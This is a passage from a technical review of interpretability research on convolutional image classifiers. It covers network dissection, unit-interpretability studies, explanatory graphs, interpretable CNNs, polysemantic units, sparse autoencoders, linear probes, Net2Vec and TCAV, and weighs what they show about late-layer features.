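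"Network Dissection" tested the effect of width by changing AlexNet. It removed the fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units, averaged each unit's map and passed the 768 averages to the classifier. After training on Places365, accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than in the standard network, but conv5 detected many more distinct concepts. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or additional concepts may not help it classify scenes.

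In one experiment, widening a network's last layer gave it more detectors without adding convolutional layers. This weakens the evidence that deeper networks have more interpretable units. There is stronger evidence that object detectors become more common from layer to layer within a single network.

### What the network learned to do

Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, and Places365 produced more than Places205. Bau and colleagues suggest that scene training encourages object detectors because a scene is made up of several objects. For example, a network can use a table and chairs as evidence of a dining room, whereas telling dog breeds apart requires finer distinctions within a single kind of object.

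Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but far fewer object detectors than networks trained with labels. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 of these self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant. None of the 12 had as many unique detectors as AlexNet trained on ImageNet or Places.

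The concepts that did appear often suited the task:

- A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, since it had never received colour as input.
- A network trained to match video frames with sounds had some units for cars and people's heads, which are common sources of sound.
- A network trained to follow moving patches through a video had mostly texture detectors. Its best match was the texture "chequered", with an overlap score of 0.167.

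The 12 tasks date from 2015 to 2017, so these results are little evidence about later self-supervised methods. Object detectors can also form without category labels. When Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to help caption photographs, many object detectors appeared in its last convolutional layer. Captions usually name the objects in a photograph but don't give their locations.

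A network's units can also change their concepts when it learns a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept the same concept and 117 changed. Among those that changed, the old and new concepts usually looked alike:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
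| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

After retraining, one unit that had detected white dogs detected waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. In 96 of the 117 changes, the unit kept responding to a shape, texture or colour, while only 13 changes were mainly between objects of a similar type. This suggests that many units with object labels still depend heavily on simple visual patterns, which retraining can attach to a new object. If so, two images of different things may activate the same late unit because they look alike.

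### Dropout, batch normalization and training time

Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained AlexNet on Places205, while keeping its architecture almost the same. Starting from different random weights made little difference to the number of detectors. Two other changes mattered more:

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and three repeats | About 50.0% | Similar numbers each time |
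| Without dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalization | 50.5% | Significantly fewer overall |

Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any particular combination of them. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations during training to keep them in a similar range. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling helps the network spread a concept over several units. In a separate test, they found that mathematically mixing the units removed most of the concept detectors without removing any information.

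The network with batch normalization was slightly more accurate than the one without it but had fewer detectors, so the number of detectors is a poor guide to how much a layer can distinguish. Batch normalization does not always prevent detectors from forming, since ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had the most unique detectors of any architecture tested.

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through Places205. Individual units often changed which concept they detected during training. Two conv5 units first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other airplanes, while a third had already reached its final concept, snowy mountains, by step 2,446. The layer as a whole did not pass through a texture or material stage before it detected objects.

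Zhou and colleagues also asked whether networks with more object detectors produce better features for new tasks. They trained linear classifiers on features from the last convolutional layer of each network, using several new sets of photographs. The classifiers tended to be more accurate when the network had more unique object detectors. But supervised networks had far more of these detectors and much higher accuracy than self-supervised ones, and this difference alone could produce much of the correlation. On some sets of object photographs, the best features came from ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the same network trained on Places365.

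### Whether larger networks have more interpretable units

Researchers can also measure how interpretable a unit is without a list of concepts, by testing whether people can predict what will activate it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks this way. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images, compared with about a million for networks trained only on ImageNet.

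In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the easiest version, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's.

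The 80% figure applies only to the test images that activate a unit most strongly. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and kept the reference images the same, people's performance fell sharply for both networks tested, a ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. People could therefore recognise what a unit's strongest activations had in common, but had much more trouble with slightly weaker ones.

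In a larger study in 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It compares each test image with the reference images using DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test images. If s is the average similarity between a test image and a set of references, the program calculates

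p = σ( α × [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant chosen to match human scores. The result, p, is high when q⁺ looks more like the strongly activating images than q⁻ does. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to the researchers' estimate of the maximum possible given the noise in the human data, 0.82. The researchers also used the program to choose units that it predicted would be especially easy or hard, and the predictions held for new participants. DreamSim is a cosine similarity between neural network features, so the method still depends on a feature distance, though one that researchers have adjusted to agree with human judgments.

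Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. When they trained a ResNet-50, the average score rose sharply in the first pass through the data, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features that people recognise easily and later replaces them with more complex ones.

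These findings do not directly contradict the ranking from dissection. Dissection counts the different concepts that appear in one late layer, and a large layer can match many concepts even if its average unit is hard to interpret. The prediction test averages over units from many layers, and a unit that responds to blue can score as well as one that responds to dogs. Still, this evidence gives little support to the broader claim that deeper or larger networks have more interpretable units. The average is also more relevant to feature distances, because every unit in the layer contributes to the distance.

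The two prediction studies differ on how a layer's depth in the network relates to its score. The 2023 study found little relation, except in the two CLIP models, where later layers scored higher. The 2024 study, which covered far more units, found that scores commonly started high, fell in the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tended to score higher, but width often increases with depth, so the two effects are hard to separate.

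Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and fully connected layers. They calculated it from the averages of 30 groups of layers, so it does not show the variation between individual units. The steady rise in score agrees with the growing share of nameable units in AlexNet, but the score drops near the end, so the layer closest to the classifier may not be the easiest to interpret.

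### The layers that dissection left out

The detector counts from network dissection all come from convolutional layers, so they do not apply to the penultimate layer of AlexNet or VGG-16, which is fully connected and which many feature distances use.

In ResNet-50, the labels carry over to the penultimate vector. But dissection assigns them from the peaks of each unit's activation map, and averaging the map can hide those peaks. Suppose a dog unit has an activation of 10 at one of its 49 positions and zero at the rest. Its average is about 0.2. Another image that activates the unit weakly, at 0.5 in every position, has an average of 0.5, so the image with no clear dog gets the higher value.

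The 2014 study offers some indirect evidence about fc7, AlexNet's penultimate layer. Zhou and colleagues passed about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half of them object photographs from ImageNet and half scenes. For each layer, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation. At the second pooling layer, object photographs made up 55 of the 100 in the ImageNet network and 47 in the scene network. At fc7, they made up 78 and 24. The penultimate layer had clearly specialised for the training task, but this result is about the layer's total activation and does not show what any single unit detects.

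The 2024 prediction study included fully connected layers, and on average their units scored slightly higher than convolutional units. It left out the final layer of each model, so the drop in the last tenth of the network occurs in the layers just before it, from which researchers usually take their feature vectors. A high score would mean only that the images that activate a unit look alike to people. The study did not test whether they share an object or only a colour.

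## Filters that respond to several patterns, and what Zhang and Zhu reported

Researchers who cite network dissection to justify late-layer distances sometimes also cite Zhang and Zhu's survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018). It reviews research on what convolutional networks represent and on how to build networks that are easier to understand, but contains no new experiments. Several of the methods it covers at most length come from Zhang and Zhu's own group, including explanatory graphs, interpretable CNNs (convolutional neural networks) and a measure called location instability. Anyone who cites the survey for what late units represent is therefore relying secondhand on that group's papers and on the work of Bau and colleagues.

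### Two statements about late layers

In their introduction, Zhang and Zhu write that "the clear semantics in high conv-layers can help people trust a network's prediction". The sentence opens a paragraph on why interpretability is valuable, so it describes a benefit that clear meanings would bring, rather than a finding that late convolutional layers have them. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) had used almost the same words in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, when they proposed a way of training late units to have clear meanings.

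Zhang and Zhu write that a filter (their word for a unit) in a high layer usually represents a mixture of patterns. Their example is a filter that responds to both the head and the tail of an object. They describe some middle layers as having clear semantic meanings, but only in networks that researchers designed or trained for that purpose. The survey therefore does not support the claim that the late units of an ordinary network each have one clear meaning.

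Filters that respond to several patterns are not strong evidence against late-layer distances either. A unit that responds to both a horse's head and its tail may still detect horses well, even though it detects heads poorly. This mixing could even help when comparing photographs by what they show, because horses seen from the front and from behind would activate the same unit. Mixing is more of a problem when the patterns belong to unrelated things.

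### Explanatory graphs

The evidence for mixed filters comes from the group's earlier paper, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (2017). Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried to separate the parts of an animal that activate the same filter. They first trained networks to distinguish one kind of animal from background images, using photographs cropped to the animal. A filter's activation map for one photograph could have several peaks, for example one on a horse's head and another on its neck.

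In an explanatory graph, each node represents one of these part patterns, so a single unit has many nodes. An edge connects a node to one in the layer above if the two tend to respond together at a steady distance and direction from each other. The method assumes that a peak caused by a real part will keep its position relative to other parts, while a peak caused by background will not. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the method, also includes peaks caused by textures among the unwanted ones.

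The program builds the graph from the top layer down. Each node in the top layer learns a usual position in the cropped photograph. Each node V in a lower layer learns its usual position relative to 15 nodes in the layer above. If V′ is one of those nodes, and the program has found it at position p(V′) in a new photograph, then it expects V at

p(V′) + μ(V) − μ(V′)

where μ is a node's usual position. Suppose a horse's ear usually lies 20 pixels above its face. Once the program has found the face, it looks for the ear 20 pixels higher. It scores each position in the unit's map by multiplying the activation there by a probability that falls with distance from the expected place, and assigns the node to the position with the highest score. During training, a separate "none" component absorbs activations that no node explains. The program adjusts the usual positions and the edges over 20 rounds,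 without any labels for parts.

One of the three questions Zhang and Zhu want to answer with the graph is how many patterns each filter contains. The graph cannot show this, because they chose the number themselves. For VGG-16, they gave each filter 40 nodes in the two lower layers they used and 20 in the two upper ones. For the ResNets, they reduced the number from 40 to 10 with depth. The method shows that a filter's responses can be divided into steadier pieces, but it does not measure how mixed the filter was.

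The survey also reports that the graph reduced errors in locating object parts by about a third compared with the second-best method, given three annotated examples of each part. In the original experiments, the part was always the head. The errors below are normalised distances between the predicted and true positions.

| Photographs | Explanatory graph | Best of nine other methods | The group's earlier method |
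|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |
| Six kinds of animal from Pascal VOC | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| Birds | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |

The reduction of a third matches the result on the ImageNet animals, where the error fell by 32% from the best of the nine. But Zhang and colleagues also compared the graph with their own earlier method, which used the part annotations to choose patterns. The graph's error was lower than that method's by 7% on the ImageNet animals, 6% on birds and almost nothing on Pascal VOC. The main advance was finding useful patterns without part labels. Because the result depends on many nodes together, it shows that the layers contain information about where the head is, but it is little evidence on whether any single unit is a head detector.

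### Location instability

To test whether a unit keeps responding to the same part, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the position of its response moves relative to fixed landmarks, such as an animal's head, back and tail. For each image *I*, they take the place p̂ where the unit's activation is highest and calculate its distance from landmark p(k), as a fraction of the diagonal of an image with width *w* and height *h*:

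d(I, k) = ‖p(k) − p̂‖ / √(w² + h²)

The unit's deviation for that landmark is the standard deviation of this distance over the images:

D(k) = √( var of d(I, k) over images )

Location instability is the average of D over all landmarks and units, calculated from only the images that activate each unit most strongly.

If a unit responds most strongly to the head in half of the images and to a leg in the other half, and the leg is always 0.3 of a diagonal from the head, the distance from its strongest response to the head landmark is 0 half of the time and 0.3 the other half. The deviation of that distance is 0.15. A unit that always responds most strongly to the shoulder, which is always 0.1 from the head, has a deviation of 0.

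On photographs of birds, the ordinary units had an instability of 0.133 in ResNet-50 and 0.140 in VGG-16, compared with 0.085 and 0.064 for the graph's nodes. The ordinary units were nearly as unstable as the imaginary head-and-leg unit. However, a unit that responded to the whole bird would also have a high instability if its peak fell on the wing in one photograph and the breast in another. Part of the nodes' advantage comes from the method itself, since the program looks for each node near an expected position.

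*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) discusses some practical advantages of the measure. The measure uses only the position of the peak, so errors in estimating the size of the region behind an activation do not affect it. Units that respond to an unnamed part, such as the area where the torso meets the tail, can also score well. But the measure assumes that the animal roughly keeps its shape. A snake's head-to-tail distance changes as it moves, so even a perfect tail detector would look unstable.

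### A different version of the dissection score

Zhang and Zhu also describe network dissection, but the score they attribute to Bau and colleagues is not the one in the original paper. The original adds up the shared and joint areas over the whole data set and then divides. The survey's version calculates a separate IoU for every image, and counts the unit as matching the concept in that image if the IoU is above 0.04. The final score is a proportion of images:

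P = (images with the concept where IoU > 0.04) / (all images with the concept)

The difference matters most for mixed units. For example, a dataset might contain 50 photographs of horses and 50 of dogs, with each animal covering 1,000 pixels. If a mixed unit marks 500 pixels on the animal in every photograph, the IoU for "horse" in each horse photograph is 500/1,000 = 0.5, so P is 1. P is also 1 for "dog". In the original score for "horse", the shared area is 50 × 500 = 25,000 pixels, and the joint area is 75,000 because it includes the 25,000 pixels that the unit marked on dogs. The IoU is therefore 0.33, whereas a unit that did not respond to dogs would have scored 0.5.

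The survey's version leaves out every photograph without the concept, so a unit's score does not fall if it also responds to other things. A high score therefore shows that a unit reliably responds to the concept, but not that it responds only to that concept. The 0.04 cut-off also has a different meaning in each version, because one score is a proportion of images and the other is an overlap.

When Zhang and colleagues used the per-image version to test part detectors in 2019, they raised the cut-off to 0.2 because they thought parts needed a stricter test than textures or colours. They scored each unit on its best-matching part and averaged the scores across units. For VGG-16 networks trained to recognise a single kind of animal, the average was 0.495. The average unit therefore overlapped well with its best-matching part in only about half of the photographs, even though the researchers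 had merged small parts into broad ones such as "head" and "torso".

### Training each unit to respond to one part

Zhang and colleagues designed interpretable CNNs to solve this problem during training. They added a penalty, called a filter loss, that pushes each late unit to respond to one part of one kind of object. The training images need no part labels.

For a unit whose activation map has *n* × *n* positions, they defined *n*² templates, one for each place where the part might be. Every template is highest at its own position μ and decreases with distance:

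t(i, j) = τ × max( 1 − β × d / n, −1 )

Here d is the number of steps from position (i, j) to μ along the rows and columns, β is 4, and τ is a small constant. On a 13 × 13 map like those in AlexNet's conv5, the template is positive within three steps of its centre and negative further away. Another template, which is negative everywhere, represents an image that does not contain the part.

The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between the unit's maps and the templates. Mutual information measures how well a map determines the template that fits it. Training lowers the loss by reducing uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the unit's category and where in the image the part is. The program assigns each unit to the category whose images activate it most. A mask layer also finds the highest activation in each map and removes activations far from it.

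Zhang and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary ones on the six kinds of animal from Pascal VOC. The average part score rose from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet and from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16. Location instability fell, but mostly for a reason other than the loss:

| Version of the network | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| With an extra ordinary layer | 0.136 | 0.125 |
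| With the extra layer and mask, but no filter loss | 0.089 | 0.094 |
| With the extra layer, mask and filter loss | 0.088 | 0.096 |

The mask alone reduced instability as much as the mask and the loss together. The loss did concentrate the units' responses, but only partly. In VGG-16, the share of activation within the area kept by the mask rose from 37% to 57%.

These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary late units each respond to a single part. If they did, the changes would have made little difference to the part scores. But a unit that responds to whole dogs, or to the ears of both dogs and cats, would also fail this test, even though people can easily state its meaning. The low scores show that ordinary units are not specialised part detectors, but they don't show that the units lack a clear meaning.

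The effect of cleaner units on accuracy depended on the task. When telling apart six kinds of animal, the interpretable version of VGG-16 was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the ordinary version. Ordinary networks did better when they only had to separate one kind of animal from other images. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method would become harder to use with many categories, because each would get only a few units. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and VGG-16's last convolutional layer has only 512 units, so at least some units must serve more than one class.

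Zhang and colleagues left residual networks such as ResNet-50 out of the experiments because, they say, the shortcuts between layers make a single activation map contain patterns from different filters. They did not measure this effect, and the explanatory graphs did include ResNets. If they are right, though, mixing may be a particular problem in residual networks, the family where unit labels carry over most directly to the penultimate vector.

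### The lipstick case

Directly after the sentence about clear semantics, Zhang and Zhu describe a network that correctly identified whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, but relied on the wrong evidence, features around the eyes.

The example comes from Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*. They trained AlexNet on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. When they either covered the mouth in two face images or pasted another mouth over it, the network's lipstick scores hardly changed. Its error rate for lipstick was 8.1%, below the average of 11.1% across all the attributes, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem.

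The photographs may explain this. *Beyond Identity* (2020) analysed the CelebA labels and found that the large majority of the men wear no lipstick, earrings or makeup. A network can therefore predict lipstick fairly well from anything that distinguishes women's faces from men's, and this will also work on test photographs from the same collection.

The two altered faces are only an illustration, but Zhang and colleagues also searched systematically for such shortcuts. They approximated the network's score for each attribute as a weighted sum of activations, then used cosine similarity to compare the weights for pairs of attributes. They had decided in advance that the attributes in 549 pairs, such as smiling and black hair, were unrelated. Similar weights for such a pair suggest that the network uses the same evidence for both attributes.

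This let them predict which combinations of attributes the network would get wrong. For the five combinations they ranked as most serious, average accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 73.8% on ordinary images. Looking inside the network revealed problems that counting labels missed. When they chose five combinations only by how unbalanced the training labels were, accuracy fell less, from 74.1% to 60.4%.

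The analysis provides limited evidence about late layers. Zhang and colleagues took the weights from AlexNet's first convolutional layer, because its maps show more precisely where the evidence lies, and did not examine what the late units responded to. They also accept that some shortcuts are hard to call wrong, since rosy cheeks may be a reasonable clue that someone is wearing makeup. Still, the case shows that a network can predict a concept accurately without depending on the part of the image where it appears. In such a network, two faces that differ only in their lipstick may have almost the same features.

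### Polysemantic units

Unlike head-and-tail units, which mix parts of one object, some units respond to different objects. Bau and colleagues show two examples from a late layer of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes. Unit 225 responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 to white ellipsoids and jets. They call both units generalisations of a concept. That seems right for unit 225, since horses and dogs are both four-legged animals. The images that activate unit 759 share only a pale, rounded shape, so the unit could lead the network to represent an aircraft and an egg as similar.

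Dissection keeps only each unit's best label, so the label for unit 225 leaves out the second animal. Such units are common; Mu and Andreas judged nearly a third of those they inspected to be polysemantic.

Some units have no visible theme. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also traced a car detector to the next layer, where the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. They attribute this to superposition, in which features share units so that the network can represent more features than it has units. Sharing causes little confusion when the features rarely appear together, because the responses of other units can usually show whether the image contains a car or a dog.

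If photographs of a cat and a car both activate a unit at 5, that unit adds nothing to the feature distance between them. The photographs will be far apart only if other units respond to them differently. One polysemantic unit therefore does little harm by itself, but its label doesn't reliably indicate what it contributes to the distance.

Researchers now try to separate mixed units with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in a layer's activation vector *a* and turns it into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In a common form, training minimises

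‖a − â‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

where â is the rebuilt vector, the entries of *z* are never negative, and λ sets how strongly the penalty favours lists with few active entries. Each entry stands for a weighted combination of units, or concept direction. For the unit that responds to cats and cars, one entry might combine it with other units that respond to fur, and another with units that respond to wheels. The autoencoder can then represent a cat and a car by different entries, even though both activate the shared unit.

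Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to CLIP's image network. The autoencoder's entries were more consistent in what they responded to than the original units, especially when there were many entries and few were active at once. The researchers scored consistency by using features from a separate image network to measure how similar the images that activate an entry are to one another. The test therefore depends on distances in that second network already reflecting what the images have in common. CLIP's image network was a transformer in these experiments, so the result doesn't show how well the method would separate the late units of a convolutional classifier.

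## Testing whether a layer contains a concept and uses it

Network dissection looks for concepts one unit at a time, but a layer can contain a concept that no single unit matches. If one unit responds to fur and another to snouts, neither detects dogs by itself, yet high activations in both are good evidence of a dog. Even when a layer contains a concept, the network may not use it to classify images. Researchers test whether a layer contains a concept by training a small classifier to predict the concept from the layer's activations. They test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and measuring how the output changes.

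### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave these small classifiers the name "probes". They recorded a layer's activations *h* for many labelled images and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from them:

probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

Training adjusts only the probe's weights W and offsets b. The network's weights stay fixed, so training the probe doesn't change the layer it measures. Each layer has a separate probe, whose accuracy on new images shows how well weighted sums of that layer's activations distinguish the classes.

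Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pooled each activation map into one number, and trained probes to predict the 1,000 classes. The errors below are for the input and for the last block of each size.

| Numbers available to the probe | Error on new images |
|---|---|
| 3 (the input's colour channels) | 99% |
| 256 | 88% |
| 512 | 76% |
| 1,024 | 51% |
| 2,048 | 31% |

Layer size cannot fully explain the drop in error. Later layers have more units, which gives their probes more inputs, but the error also fell across blocks of the same size, from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 units and from 41% to 31% over the three with 2,048.

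The error falls in later layers because a linear classifier can use their information more easily, not because they contain more information about the image. Each layer's activations are calculated from earlier ones, so information can be lost but never added. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same photograph printed as a page of digits. The digits contain everything in the picture, but a person can't recognise the lion from them.

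A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, before any training. The probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. MNIST is an easy test, but this result is a good reason to use an untrained copy of the network as a baseline. Probes with too many inputs can fit chance patterns in their training images, which is one reason to pool the maps first.

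### Single units and combinations

A probe can be trained on labels other than the classes the network learned. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained one classifier for each concept in Broden, the labelled dataset used in network dissection, and compared it with the best single unit for that concept. They expected combinations of units to do better because a layer usually has far fewer units than concepts to represent.

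They set two tasks. In the segmentation task, the classifier had to mark where in the image the concept appears:

M(x) = σ( w₁[A₁(x) > T₁] + w₂[A₂(x) > T₂] + … )

Aₖ(x) is the activation of unit *k* at a given position in image *x*, and Tₖ is the unit's threshold, set as in dissection. Each bracket is 1 if the activation is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights *w*, σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier marks every position where this number is above one half. In the classification task, the classifier predicted only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image, using the average of each unit's activation map.

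The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet.

| Layer | Marking where the concept is | Deciding whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single unit is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so a well-trained combination should never do worse than that unit. Most of the exceptions seem to come from a shortage of examples. Of the 133 concepts that did worse in classification at conv5, 103 had at most 20 training images. Very small objects also caused problems in segmentation. The lower segmentation figure at conv5 is therefore weak evidence that concepts have moved into single units by that layer.

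Fong and Vedaldi report that combinations of units often improved on single units by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and five to six in self-supervised networks. So dissection found few object detectors in self-supervised networks partly because some concepts are spread over several units.

To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi retrained the classifiers using only the units with the largest weights. In the classification task at conv5, results for most categories had stopped improving by the time the classifier used about 50 units, though scenes needed only about 15. In segmentation, accuracy peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Part of this variation reflects the difficulty of training, since adding more units made the results worse for parts and materials.

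In many of the photographs containing a dog or a train, the mask of the best single unit for that concept also did not overlap the object at all, often because no activation passed the threshold. Network dissection adds up areas over the whole data set, so strong responses in a few photographs can hide the absence of any in many others. Among photographs with some overlap, the combinations of units for dogs and airplanes still marked recognisable regions in those where they did worst.

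Fong and Vedaldi also treated each concept's list of weights as a vector and compared concepts by cosine similarity, which is one minus the cosine distance. The nearest neighbours of "dog" at conv5 depended on the task:

| Task used to learn the weights | Nearest concepts to "dog" |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73) |
| Classification | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52) |

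Two concept directions can be close because the concepts are similar in kind, or only because they occur in the same photographs. A classifier can use anything that tends to appear with a dog to decide whether a photograph contains one, but to outline the dog it needs units that respond to animal bodies, which also suit cats and horses. Headboards often appear in photographs of bedrooms, and "headboard" was the nearest concept to "bedroom", at 0.90.

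### Concept directions and class scores

Alain and Bengio's probes and Net2Vec test whether a concept is present in a layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tests whether the concept affects the network's output. Its method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), trains a linear classifier to separate images that show a concept, such as stripes, from random images, using their activations in one layer. The concept direction *v* is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the side with stripes.

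TCAV then measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations of an image move a tiny distance in that direction:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) is the list of activations for image *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class's score before the softmax. The gradient ∇h lists the rate at which the score changes as each activation increases. In a layer with two units, if the gradient is (3, −1) and the concept direction is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. A small step towards the concept raises the class's score by 1.8 times the step's length.

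The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the "zebra" score very slightly in every picture of a zebra gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Each class's score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient, and therefore the sign of S, is the same for every image. The TCAV score becomes informative in earlier layers, where a concept's effect can vary with the image.

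Any set of images will produce some direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They kept a result only if the scores differed consistently from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test ruled out a result from one layer that made "dotted" appear important for recognising zebras. "Striped" had the highest score in all the layers whose results passed the test.

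The TCAV paper checked its method against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. The captions were usually correct in some training sets and often wrong in others. The paper then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which should stay high only if the network had learned from the picture itself. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, however accurate the captions had been, but for cucumbers their reliance on the picture varied. TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

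Fifty people tried to answer the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. TCAV clearly did better, though a caption and a picture are unusually easy to separate compared with a concept and its usual surroundings, which appear together in ordinary photographs.

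### When a probe detects the surroundings

A probe for horses may learn to recognise pasture, since most photographs of horses include some. It would then be accurate on ordinary photographs even if the layer contained little information about horses. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do in this way. They used activations from late in ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, and followed these steps for each one:

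1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on more images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from other images without the object.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain the object.

The second probe had no labelled examples of the object but was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the similarity was 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms.

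Some similarity was inevitable, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the first. A few of the mistakes may also have been images that contained the object but weren't labelled with it. Even so, the gap was only seven percentage points, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a probe has found the intended concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then tested the probes on objects placed on backgrounds from random images that did not contain the concept. They also divided each probe's decision into contributions from different positions in the image, and measured how much of the evidence for the concept came from the object. The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained to match the object's outline. Some probes had a separate weight for each position in an activation map, while others had one weight for the whole map.

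| Probe | Ordinary images | New backgrounds | Evidence located on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate weights | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, one weight per map | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline, separate weights | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline, one weight per map | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probes did little better than guessing. Pasted objects look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. But the probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same kind of image, so the ordinary probes must have depended heavily on background. Pictures generated to match the directions were consistent with this. The ordinary direction for "car" produced roads and vegetation, and many probes for "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

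Using one weight per map improved most of the results. It prevents a probe from giving the top left corner more weight than the centre, and leaves far fewer weights that can fit chance patterns in 100 training images. ResNet-50 averages each of its last maps to form the penultimate vector, so a probe on that vector already has one weight per map. More training images also helped ordinary probes, presumably because a larger set includes more horses without pasture and more pasture without horses.

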